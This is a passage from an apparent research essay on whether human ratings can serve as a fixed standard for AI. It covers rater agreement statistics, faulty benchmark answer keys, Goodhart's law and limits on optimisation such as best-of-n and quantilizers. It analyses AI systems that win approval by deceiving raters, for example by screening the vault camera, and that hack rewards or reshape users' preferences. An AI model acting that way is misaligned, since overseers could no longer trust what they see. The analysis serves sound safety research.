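*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the hypothesis to people. If brains share the representation that AI models are approaching, then models should match recordings of brain activity better when they are larger, trained on more kinds of task, or trained on pictures as well as text. Such matches would show that people and models arrange inputs in similar ways, but that similarity alone would not give a rater everything needed to judge an AI system.

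### Same neighbours, different borders

Two minds can agree on which things are alike and still draw the boundary between categories in different places. For example, two raters might agree on how to order 1,000 seats that change gradually from a high-backed dining chair to a backless stool, and on which seats are most alike. One rater calls the first 600 seats "chairs", while the other calls only the first 500 "chairs". They would score perfectly on neighbour overlap, which measures whether they judge the same seats to be most alike, but they would disagree about whether 100 of the seats are chairs.

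Sometimes a large gap between items makes one border more natural than the others. But two networks can represent every item with the same nearest neighbours and still have gaps in different places. Suppose six houses stand along a road at 0, 10, 20, 45, 55 and 65 metres. In another village, the last three houses are a kilometre further on. Each house has the same two nearest neighbours in both villages, but people would probably describe the first village as one row and the second as two hamlets. Gröger and colleagues' finding about distances matters for categories because a boundary that seems obvious in one network's representation may not stand out in another's.

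Labels can help a developer set a category's boundary, but only as precisely as the raters agree on it. If a system arranges inputs much as the raters do, that may be enough for it to apply their concept as they would in clear cases. For the 100 disputed seats, the system has to follow one rater or the other, and its understanding of chairs doesn't determine which one.

A feature that matches a human concept in most tests may differ from it elsewhere. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found one unit in a language model that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that the familiar name encourages people to assume the unit represents the human concept. They expect careful inspection to reveal differences even where people and machines seem to share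 a concept.

### Concepts that people lack

AlphaZero is a useful test because it learned chess by playing itself, without human games. Researchers have found counterparts of human concepts such as king safety in chess-playing networks, and human-like concepts in AlphaZero itself. This supports the idea that a shared environment can lead different minds to similar categories. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not.

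Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal representations for directions associated with its plans. They kept as concepts those that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that another AI could learn and use. They then gave four leading grandmasters chess puzzles illustrating each concept. The players first tried to find the best move, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same positions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

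The players' percentage scores correspond to the following numbers of correct answers:

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's moves | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the players improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52, though the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. This is encouraging but weak evidence of learning, because the later puzzles may have been easier and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's help.

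In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn move that would weaken the opponent's defences. The grandmaster had put the bishop on a more natural square, but called AlphaZero's choice "clever" after seeing its calculations. Another player found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but later missed a related one, apparently giving more weight to recovering lost material. In the final round, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one.

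Schut and colleagues suggest that some of the differences came from different aims. A human player has limited energy and may simplify a winning position or set traps for a fallible opponent. AlphaZero assumes that its opponent will play as well as it does, and nothing in its training rewards a quick win. Minds with different aims can therefore learn different patterns from the same game. Wentworth's hypothesis allows for this because it does not require every mind to use every natural abstraction. As a result, a rater may have no concept for the reason behind a system's choice.

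Chess also makes such concepts unusually easy to test. The rules determine who has won, and AlphaZero's record of winning gave the players reason to take its strange moves seriously. Someone asked to accept an AI's unfamiliar concept of a safe plan would have no comparable record to rely on.

### New words and a division of labour

Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines have different concepts. They deny that larger models will close this gap, and expect it to widen as AI systems surpass people at more tasks. They propose inventing words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn. A good word would be specific enough to be informative and general enough to use often, and people could combine it with words they already know.

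In a small demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model's vocabulary. They used preference data to train the numbers that represent each new word and left the rest of the model unchanged. One word let users control the length of the model's responses, another produced more varied responses, and a third stood for the model's own notion of a good response. Length is easy to check, so the demonstration provides little evidence about words for concepts that people do not yet understand. Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. A word trained on raters' preferences could also inherit their systematic errors.

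*Constituting What Counts*, a 2026 proposal for a translation interface, would have people decide which lasting things exist in a scene and have the AI infer the events and processes that happen to them. The SmartVault's owner, for example, would specify the diamond, and the AI would report that a thief had moved it or that a machine was replacing its atoms. The proposal gives people the first task because of their accountability and their place in the situation, and does not claim that machines are incapable of it.

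This would keep the AI's answers connected to things the owner cares about, though she would still need a way to tell whether its account of events was honest. This also depends on people having named the right things, and they could not have named the tiny machines in Christiano's example because they had no concept of them.

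## How accurate, unanimous and stable are human judgements?

People who have all the concepts they need to answer a question can still misapply them, disagree about how to apply them, or change their minds partway through a batch. A fixed standard needs judgements that are accurate, shared and stable, but judgements can have any one of these properties without the others.

### Mistakes in expert answer keys

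Human judgement should be most reliable in mathematics and programming, because experts write the answer keys and have time to check them. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flags before Epoch published new scores. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that Epoch had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, which is 42 per cent of the set. Research-level problems were corrected or removed no more often (19 of 50) than those in the easier tiers (128 of 300). The 42 per cent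 covers errors of every kind, so the share of problems with a wrong reference answer may be smaller. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the corrected version showed a significant increase in AI mathematical ability.

Some errors had been found earlier because models' answers differed from the answer key. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, several models had correctly answered one public problem as printed. The printed statement contained a mistake, so the key gave the answer to a different problem. In another case the error was in the automatic grader, and Epoch had to regrade old solutions.

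A model's disagreement with an answer key is stronger evidence of an error in the key when the model is more accurate. Suppose that a tenth of the key's answers are wrong, and that models never make the same mistakes as the key. A model that is right 30 per cent of the time will disagree with the key on 73 questions in 100. The key is right in 63 of these cases and wrong in 10, or about one in seven. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time will disagree with the key on 14.5 questions in 100, and the key will be wrong in 10 of these, or 69 per cent. Checking disagreements will miss any errors that the models share with the key.

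OpenAI used repeated failure in a similar way to audit SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. In each problem, a model must fix a reported fault in an open-source program. The model passes if its version passes hidden tests, which come from the change that originally fixed the fault. OpenAI had created the set in 2024 to exclude unfair problems, and three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

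OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138, or 82 problems:

- In 49 problems, the tests demanded particular details that a correct solution did not need. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned.
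- In 26 problems, the tests checked for work that the description had not requested. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because o3, a strong model, kept failing them, so the sample over-represents problems with unfair tests. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16 per cent of the full set of 500. The true share could be higher, because the audit left out the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably, and problems whose tests accept bad code would probably be among those.

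A model's agreement with a faulty answer key can also be a bad sign. OpenAI grew suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem description did not clearly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had already learned about the parameter from the program's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some problems.

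OpenAI advised developers to switch to another set, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew that advice after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 of them were broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the whole set was broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth.

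Leading models had passed 80.3 per cent of these tasks. If every broken task had rejected correct work, a model could have scored above about 70 per cent only by guessing or remembering unstated details. But some tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass, so the benchmark can overrate a model on some tasks and underrate it on others. The engineers chose this lack of checking as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent for the agents.

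These audits do not show that the experts were bad at their jobs. Many of the tests were written to check one particular change to one program, and they did that. They became a poor standard when other people used them to judge every possible solution. The faults were also found by experts, though with more reviewers per problem and with strong models' failed solutions to help them decide where to look.

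### Agreement beyond chance

An answer key does not show any disagreement among the people who could have written it. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met at Harvard for two days to grade AI-written proofs. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair, a standard that mathematics journals often use. Some proofs were so borderline that the final scores were slightly uncertain.

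The share of items on which two raters agree can be misleading, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Suppose that two editors each approve 80 summaries out of 100. If they chose at random, both would approve 64 per cent of the summaries and both would reject 4 per cent, so they would agree on 68 per cent. If they actually agree on 76 per cent, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. They have gone a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

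Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, matters most when one answer is rare. Suppose two inspectors each flag two plans in 100 as unsafe but choose different ones. They agree on 96 per cent of the plans but never agree that a plan is unsafe, which is the judgement that matters. Kappa is about −0.02, because chance alone would give slightly more agreement. A high kappa does not guarantee accuracy, however, because two raters who make the same systematic error can agree perfectly.

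People can agree closely when they mark exams. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 high-school students' answers to 14 mathematics problems. An expert marked each one against a scheme that awarded points for particular steps. A second evaluator then marked 50 of the answers without seeing the first marks, and gave the same score to 82 per cent. The other nine scores differed by less than two points. These figures are not corrected for chance, but none of the four AI judges gave the expert's exact score more than 38 per cent of the time, and each differed from it by at least two points on more than a quarter of the answers.

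Agreement was far lower when raters judged what had happened to research questions in later papers. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, had computer systems generate astronomy questions using only papers published before a cut-off date. Raters then read abstracts of later papers and judged whether those papers had answered each question, partly addressed it, raised it without resolving it, or not addressed it. They also judged what had happened to the question's premise.

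Two human raters, a non-expert and a professional annotation team, labelled 90 questions. The non-expert had created one of the systems under test but did not know which system had produced each question. The raters agreed on only 41 to 44 per cent of the labels, compared with roughly 30 per cent expected by chance, and kappa was 0.17 on both judgements. Since one rater was not an expert, the study does not measure how often two astronomers would agree.

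Even on the 31 questions where the professional team felt surest, its agreement with the study's main AI judge was only 0.11. Two recent AI models from different companies had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, but each had only 0.21 with the professional team. A developer who had checked the models only against each other would have thought the labels about three times as reliable as the human comparison suggested.

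Mao blames the labels more than the raters, because the instructions never specified how sceptical a reader should be before calling a question "substantially" answered. Mao therefore treats a figure such as "39 per cent answered" as meaningless unless the rater is named. Comparisons between systems scored by the same judge held up better than such figures. Mao used three AI judges to test four claims about which systems did best, and although some comparisons ended in ties, no judge reversed any of the claims.

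### When more than one answer is reasonable

Raters can disagree without any of them having made a mistake. Guerdan and colleagues use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a single rater finds more than one answer reasonable, such as when judging a possibly toxic comment. Such cases can mislead a developer who is choosing an AI judge.

Suppose later papers settle most of a research question but leave one part open. A human rater and an AI judge both consider "answered" and "partly addressed" reasonable labels, but each can record only one. If the human habitually picks the more generous label and the AI picks the stricter one, their labels will differ every time, even though they have the same view of the papers. A second AI judge that considers only "answered" acceptable would match the human perfectly. A developer who chose the judge that agreed more often with the human's labels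 would pick the one that understood the case less well.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. In the example, the human and the first AI would then mark the same two labels, and the second AI would mark only one. This is more work for raters, but it lets the developer distinguish someone who sees two acceptable answers from someone who is sure of one.

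When raters differ because they read the question differently, the spread of their answers may be a better target than the majority answer. In the survey about John's rowboat, 64 per cent of people chose the boat with the replaced planks. A system that predicts everyone will choose it and a system that predicts a split of 64 to 36 both match the majority answer, but the squared difference from the true share is 0.36², or about 0.13, for the first and zero for the second. Only the second prediction would show a user that another person might well give the opposite answer.

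The spread of human answers is the wrong target when a question has one correct answer. If 36 per cent of raters add up a bill wrongly, a system that learns to match the spread will give a wrong total 36 per cent of the time. Someone must therefore decide whether a question has one correct answer before using the spread as a target. The spread also depends on who is asked. The split over the rowboat, for example, varied from country to country.

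### Standards that move while people use them

Raters may also change what they are looking for as they work. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues called this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study in which nine practitioners used a tool for building automatic checks on AI outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered some of those criteria only with the help of grading. Some added a criterion after seeing an unexpected kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted an existing criterion to suit what the model was producing.

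A grader may change her criteria because she has learned something. If she marks 20 summaries for clarity and then finds one that is clear but invents a quotation, she would be right to start marking for accuracy too. But her first 20 marks measure only clarity, and unless she revises them, a model trained on the whole batch would be trained on two standards as if they were one. It is more worrying if she reinterprets a criterion to suit the system she is grading, because the system has then influenced the standard she judges it by.

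Later evaluation projects plan for such changes. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) treat persistent disagreement among experts as a sign that a definition is ambiguous, and rewrite the definition. Once the experts can apply the standards consistently, the team freezes the standards and adjusts only the AI judge that will apply them. This prevents anyone from changing the standards to suit the judge, but the standards may not cover a kind of failure that nobody saw during drafting.

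Ratings can change even when the criteria and the system stay the same. In an experiment reported in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six AI models for three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. Beforehand, each person saw a page describing the model. The page was accurate for a third of them, described a stronger model for another third, so that someone using GPT-3.5 might think it was GPT-5, and described a weaker model for the rest.

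Before using the model, people who expected a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a weaker one. The gap was smaller after three tasks, but it remained. The quality of people's work depended on which model they actually used, while how the model had been described to them had no statistically clear effect. How far they changed their opinion of the model depended on whether it had met their expectations and how capable they felt using it, but the quality of their work did not predict the change.

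Morabito and colleagues conclude that users' ratings measure expectations at least as much as they measure the model. That goes somewhat beyond their experiment, which asked for overall impressions of a named model after one session. Reputation has much less chance to influence people who compare two anonymous answers, though they may sometimes recognise a model from its style. The experiment's measure of quality was also imperfect, because GPT-5 scored the work and its scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those of human raters. The human raters agreed with one another no better.

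### Does the skill to judge fade?

Raters could also lose their expertise over months or years. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that this is already happening, because people keep their expertise by doing the work, and AI systems increasingly do the work while people check it. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may become less able to notice what a contract has left out.

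The article combines two effects that need different evidence. One is automation bias, in which people stop checking a system because it is usually right. In the flight-simulator studies the article cites, pilots made errors about 55 per cent of the time when the automated system was wrong and they had the information to catch the mistake. Those pilots still had the skill to check. The other effect is the loss of the skill itself, and the article gives no measurements of it. A direct test would compare how well people do a task unaided before and after a long period of relying on AI. The article also acknowledges that Anthropic, whose data on AI use it cites, declines to predict widespread loss of skill.

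There is some evidence that people practise less when they trust a system more. In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, people who thought they had a stronger model submitted acronyms about twice as close to the model's wording as those who thought they had a weaker one. Doing less of the work in one session does not show that people have lost the ability to do it.

AI systems can also overtake human raters even when the raters get no worse. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, human experts answer about 65 per cent correctly. The World Economic Forum article compares this with 39 per cent for GPT-4 in 2023 and about 94 per cent for the leading model in 2026. It also cites scores well above 90 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, but these are weaker evidence because OpenAI abandoned that programming benchmark, both because of faulty tests and because models had seen some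 of the answers.

### The case for structured expert judgement

Goldfarb and colleagues argue that expert judgement is dependable enough to base evaluations on if experts work in the right conditions. They draw on a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that expert intuition is reliable where patterns are stable and experts get long practice with feedback. Long-range political forecasting lacks these conditions, and experts do badly at it. Other research shows that simple rules often outperform experts' unstructured judgement. Goldfarb and colleagues take this as a reason to turn experts' reasoning into explicit procedures.

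Their team interviewed senior experts about how AI systems handle the news and wrote standards from what it learned. Two other experts then applied the standards separately. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which serves the same purpose as kappa and can be written as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and the team set 0.67 as the lowest acceptable value. The results compare well with most of the other human ratings in these studies:

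| What people judged | Who judged it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Marks for exam answers in mathematics (Mao and colleagues) | Two evaluators, 50 answers | 82% identical marks |
| Type of source cited (Goldfarb and colleagues) | Two experts, about 150 sources | α = 0.83 |
| Whether an answer was politically neutral (Goldfarb and colleagues) | Two experts, about 160 answers | α = 0.72 |
| Whether a source was state-controlled (Goldfarb and colleagues) | Two experts, about 150 sources | α = 0.69 |
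| Which way an answer leaned politically (Goldfarb and colleagues) | Two experts, about 100 answers | α = 0.65 |
| Whether a user's message was collaborative or directive (Morabito and colleagues) | Three annotators, 100 messages | κ = 0.51 |
| Whether later papers had answered a research question (Mao) | A non-expert and a professional team, 90 questions | κ = 0.17 |

The measures are not strictly comparable, and the samples are small. Few sources were state-controlled, so the true alpha for state control could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.52 to 0.83. Still, two experts using written rules agreed fairly well on neutrality, a question on which one might expect experts to keep disagreeing.

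The expert standards also made a large difference to AI judges. The team compared its own judge, which used the standards, with two that AI coding agents had built from a short description of the task. In identifying problematic sources, the team's judge reached a kappa of 0.79 with the experts, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the other two. It did less well at ranking whole answers by the quality of their sources, where its correlation with the experts was 0.37, but the other two had even lower correlations.

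This is good evidence that experts can apply a shared standard consistently, but much weaker evidence that the standard is right. Under the team's rules, for example, a state-funded broadcaster with editorial independence, such as the BBC, does not count as state-controlled. Another panel could classify such broadcasters differently, and its experts might agree with one another just as well. Goldfarb and colleagues, who are affiliated with a company that builds such evaluations, say that expert consensus is not objective truth and that a different panel might set different targets.

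The conditions from the 2009 paper also limit where the case applies. Teachers mark thousands of similar answers and find out when they mark one wrongly. Someone who approves an AI system's plan for protecting a diamond may never learn whether it worked, so they have little chance to develop intuition we could trust.

Structure can also produce agreement by removing doubts the experts had. When the two experts disagreed, a senior expert chose the final label, and the AI judge learned from that label as though there had been no dispute. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that this discards ambiguity that may be meaningful. They plan to record contested cases as contested so they can test whether an AI system recognises when a confident answer would be a mistake.

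## Why would optimisation find the cases where human judgement fails?

Someone who misjudges only one plan in 10,000 is an excellent judge of plans picked at random. But developers train an AI system, or search through its outputs, until the ratings are high, and an output can get a high rating either because it is good or because the rater misjudges it. The share of mistakes among the chosen outputs therefore depends on how strongly developers optimise for ratings as well as on the rater.

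### Goodhart's law

In 1975, writing about British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

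- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also selects for errors in the scores. The top-rated plan out of a hundred is probably good, but its rating is probably also too generous.
- Extremal: selection leads to unusual situations in which the score and the goal no longer go together. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than its designers allowed for.
- Causal: someone changes the score without changing the goal. A teacher who alters her pupils' marks has not taught them anything.
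- Adversarial: someone with other aims takes advantage of the score. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill.

The categories overlap. When a thief puts a screen in front of the SmartVault's camera, the failure is causal because the screen changes the footage without protecting the diamond. It is also extremal if the raters have only judged footage from uncovered cameras. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional kind does not seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The distinction still matters in practice, because *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional errors the easiest to deal with, since Bayesian reasoning can correct for them, and extremal errors harder to anticipate, since the change is sudden.

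In RLHF, the reward model can mispredict the rater, and the rater can misjudge the output. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) recommends collecting fresh ratings during training, which helps with the first error by keeping the reward model up to date. The paper's experiments don't cover the second error, in which raters choose an answer that only appears to match what they want. Fresh ratings from the same people would repeat that error.

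### Ordinary errors and extreme ones

The simplest model treats a plan's score as its true value V plus an error X. If V and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the best estimate of V is proportional to the score. The constant of proportionality is the covariance of V with the score, divided by the variance of the score. Because X is independent of V, that covariance is just the variance of V, so

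expected V, given a score of s = s × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²),

where σ_V and σ_X are the standard deviations of the true values and the errors. If these are 2 and 1, the fraction is 4/5, and a plan that scores 10 is worth 8 on average. If errors vary as much as true values, the plan is worth only 5. The score is too flattering in both cases, but choosing a higher-scoring plan always helps. As *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out, true value could never fall as the score rose if this were the only kind of error.

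The result changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential rule would imply, as happens with financial returns. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the true values have much lighter tails and are independent of these errors, the expected true value of the plans that reach a required score falls back to the average for all plans as that score rises.

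We can see this by comparing two raters of plans whose true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One rater's errors are also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The other overrates every plan by at least 1 point, and by more than x points with probability 1/x³.

| Minimum score | Average true value with normal errors | Average true value with heavy-tailed errors |
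|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

The second rater overrates one plan in a thousand by more than 10 points, but fewer than one plan in 10²³ is really worth 10, so when she scores a plan at 10, the score is nearly always an error. The standard deviation of her errors is 0.87, slightly lower than the first rater's, so a developer who checked only the typical size of the errors would miss the problem.

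Selecting hard on a score can backfire even when the score correlates highly with true value. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied true values confined to a fixed range, with heavy-tailed errors in the score. They suggest that at a correlation of 0.99, selecting less than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. In another of their models, where true values are also heavy-tailed, selection becomes counterproductive only when it is far stronger.

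All these results assume that errors are independent of true value, which is doubtful for human raters. If a plan tampers with the camera, the tampering causes both its low value and its large error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption. When true values and errors are normally distributed, expected true value still rises with the score, provided that true values vary more than errors. But in the paper's heavy-tailed example, where worse plans tend to have larger errors, extreme selection drives true value down to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case, in which expected true value falls without limit even though errors average zero at every level of true value.

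Even without heavy tails, optimisation can fail if a scorer's errors depend on a plan's true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a scorer that makes no errors about very good or very bad plans but fairly large ones about mediocre plans. Selecting only for extremely high scores then returns mediocre plans, because such scores are much more likely to come from a large error than from exceptional quality. They found that scores from the open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, but thought that the errors were probably not independent of true value.

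Developers can also rule out enormous errors by limiting the rating scale. A rater who can only approve or reject a plan cannot overrate it by 100 points. But she can still approve a plan that only looks successful, and this becomes a serious problem when real successes are rare.

### Rare fakes and rarer successes

Suppose the SmartVault's owner approves every plan that really protects the diamond, and also 1 plan in 10,000 that only appears to. She rejects everything else. The proportion of fakes among the plans she approves depends on how common real protection is:

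| Plans that really protect the diamond | Share of approved plans that are fakes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

The owner is equally good at judging plans in every row. In the last row, for every million plans, about one works and about 100 fool her. To cut the share of fakes to 1 per cent, she would have to be fooled by only one plan in 100 million, 10,000 times less often than she is now. Adding raters who watch the same footage would not achieve this, since a good fake would fool all of them.

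Optimisation becomes more likely to find the cases where human judgement fails as people give AI systems harder tasks. In the comments on ARC's report, one participant doubted that optimisation would find plans that tamper with the sensors. Tampering would score no higher than real success, so there might not be enough selection pressure to find the presumably narrow path to it. The reply was that real success gets harder as tasks become more sophisticated, whereas tampering stays about equally hard. For example, protecting a diamond from an army is harder than protecting it from thieves with crowbars, but putting up a screen that shows the diamond as safe is equally hard in both cases.

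The owner could allow for this if she knew the proportions. In the last row of the table, she should conclude that any plan she is inclined to approve is 99 per cent likely to be a fake, and refuse to run it. That would protect her from the fakes, but she would also refuse the one plan in a million that works. She also has no easy way to find out the proportions, because she would have to recognise the fakes in order to count them.

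### Limiting the search

A developer can reduce the danger by searching less. In best-of-n sampling, the system proposes n plans and the developer keeps the one with the highest rating. The chosen plan can be a fake only if at least one of the n plans is, so

P(chosen plan is a fake) ≤ n × p,

where p is the chance that a single proposed plan is a fake. With p at 1 in 10,000, choosing the best of 16 plans carries a risk of at most 0.16 per cent. For 10,000 plans the bound is 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing, and the chance that they include at least one fake is in fact about 63 per cent.

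The bound holds for any pattern of rating errors because best-of-n can only return outputs that the unoptimised system generated. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the practical ability to find a rare exploit depends on how likely the exploit was to begin with and how many samples are drawn.

Searching less also loses little quality when quality is normally distributed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that even perfect selection from n samples then improves on the average by at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations. The best of 16 samples is about 1.8 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above. The larger search slightly more than doubles the improvement, but makes the sample about 400 times as likely to include a fake.

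Drawing more samples can therefore help up to a point and then hurt. Suppose a plan's chance of protecting the diamond equals its position in the owner's ranking, so that a plan she rates above 70 per cent of the others works 70 per cent of the time. The exception is the top 1 in 10,000, which are all fakes. A plan picked at random works half the time. Her favourite of 16 works 94 per cent of the time, and her favourite of 100 works 98 per cent. Her favourite of 10,000 works only 37 per cent of the time, which is worse than picking at random.

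*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this turning point the hacking threshold. In the example, it comes at about 100 samples, but the owner would not notice it from the ratings because they keep improving. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) describes the same gap between how good an output looks and how good it is. The output chosen from n samples outscores a fresh one with probability n/(n + 1), while the loss from errors in the scores can grow with the square root of n.

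Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, apply a similar limit to an agent's choices. The agent starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person would take. It ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If q is 1/16, the risk of a fake is again at most 0.16 per cent. The limit keeps the risk low even if nobody knows which actions are dangerous, as long as they are rare in the base distribution.

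Quantilization works best when good actions are fairly common but clearly better than the typical one. If only one plan in a million protects the diamond, a quantilizer with q at 1/16 will choose such a plan at most once in 62,500 attempts. Reducing q to 1/10,000 would not help the owner much, because 99 per cent of her top-rated plans are fakes. Small risks also add up. If each choice has a 0.16 per cent risk of being a fake, 1,000 independent choices have about an 80 per cent chance of including at least one.

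*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) starts from the related intuition that outputs a base model would rarely produce are more likely to score highly because of errors in the scoring. In reinforcement learning, developers usually discourage such outputs with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made an output, averaged over the trained system's outputs.

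KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a rare behaviour becomes much more common. For best-of-n, it is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.84 for 16 samples. If a system went from proposing fakes once in 10,000 times to once in 10, and nothing else changed, its KL divergence would be only 0.60. By this measure it would be closer to the original system than best-of-16 is, despite being far more dangerous. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are heavy-tailed, a system can get an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence and be no more useful than before. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the KL penalty does lead to more useful systems.

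### Raters who see only part of the situation

The owner approves fakes because she sees the footage, not the vault. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) proves a general result about raters who, like her, see only part of what happens. If optimising for a rater's estimates leads to a plan worse than the best one available, she must overestimate that plan more than she overestimates the best one, underestimate it less, or both.

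The result follows from a little algebra. Write the rater's estimate of a plan as V + O − U, where V is its true value, O is how much she overestimates it on average, and U is how much she underestimates it. If A is the best plan and the system chooses B, then

V(B) + O(B) − U(B) ≥ V(A) + O(A) − U(A).

Since V(B) is smaller than V(A), B must have a larger O or a smaller U.

Lang and colleagues call the first possibility deceptive inflation, and a hidden theft is an example. They call the second overjustification, which involves no false impression. For example, a plan to line the vault's walls with steel might be worth 10 points, but the owner cannot see the steel and gives the plan 6. Another plan, to post guards in front of the camera, is worth 8 points, and she gives it 8. A system that maximises her ratings will choose the guards, giving up two points of protection for protection she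 can see.

Modelling what the rater can see and what she infers from it would help. Lang and colleagues found that this sometimes makes it possible to work out what she wants from her choices, but that in other situations her choices could still reflect different preferences.

### Raters whom the system can change

An AI system that interacts with people can also change what they approve of, so the rater's standard may not stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats a person's preferences as part of the situation that an AI's actions can alter. It compares eight definitions of what the AI should aim for when preferences can change, and finds that each either risks encouraging unwanted influence or makes the AI too cautious.

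Human judgement is hard to use as a fixed standard when a system can change it. Someone who now rates careful news reports at 8 and outraged commentary at 5 might rate the commentary at 9 after a month of watching it. Evaluating the system by their later tastes would reward it for changing them. Using their present tastes would prevent that, but would also count it as a failure if they learned to enjoy opera. Requiring both sets of tastes to agree would rule out much of what people value in education.

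El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a milder form of the problem, in which developers underestimate how easily people are influenced. An algorithm makes 100 recommendations to a user, each represented by a number. The user starts with a preferred number, but each recommendation pulls that preference towards what the user has already seen. After each recommendation, the user says whether the next number should be higher or lower. The developers test 100,000 versions of the algorithm on a simulated user who is much less easily influenced than the real one. The versions differ in how far they adjust to each answer.

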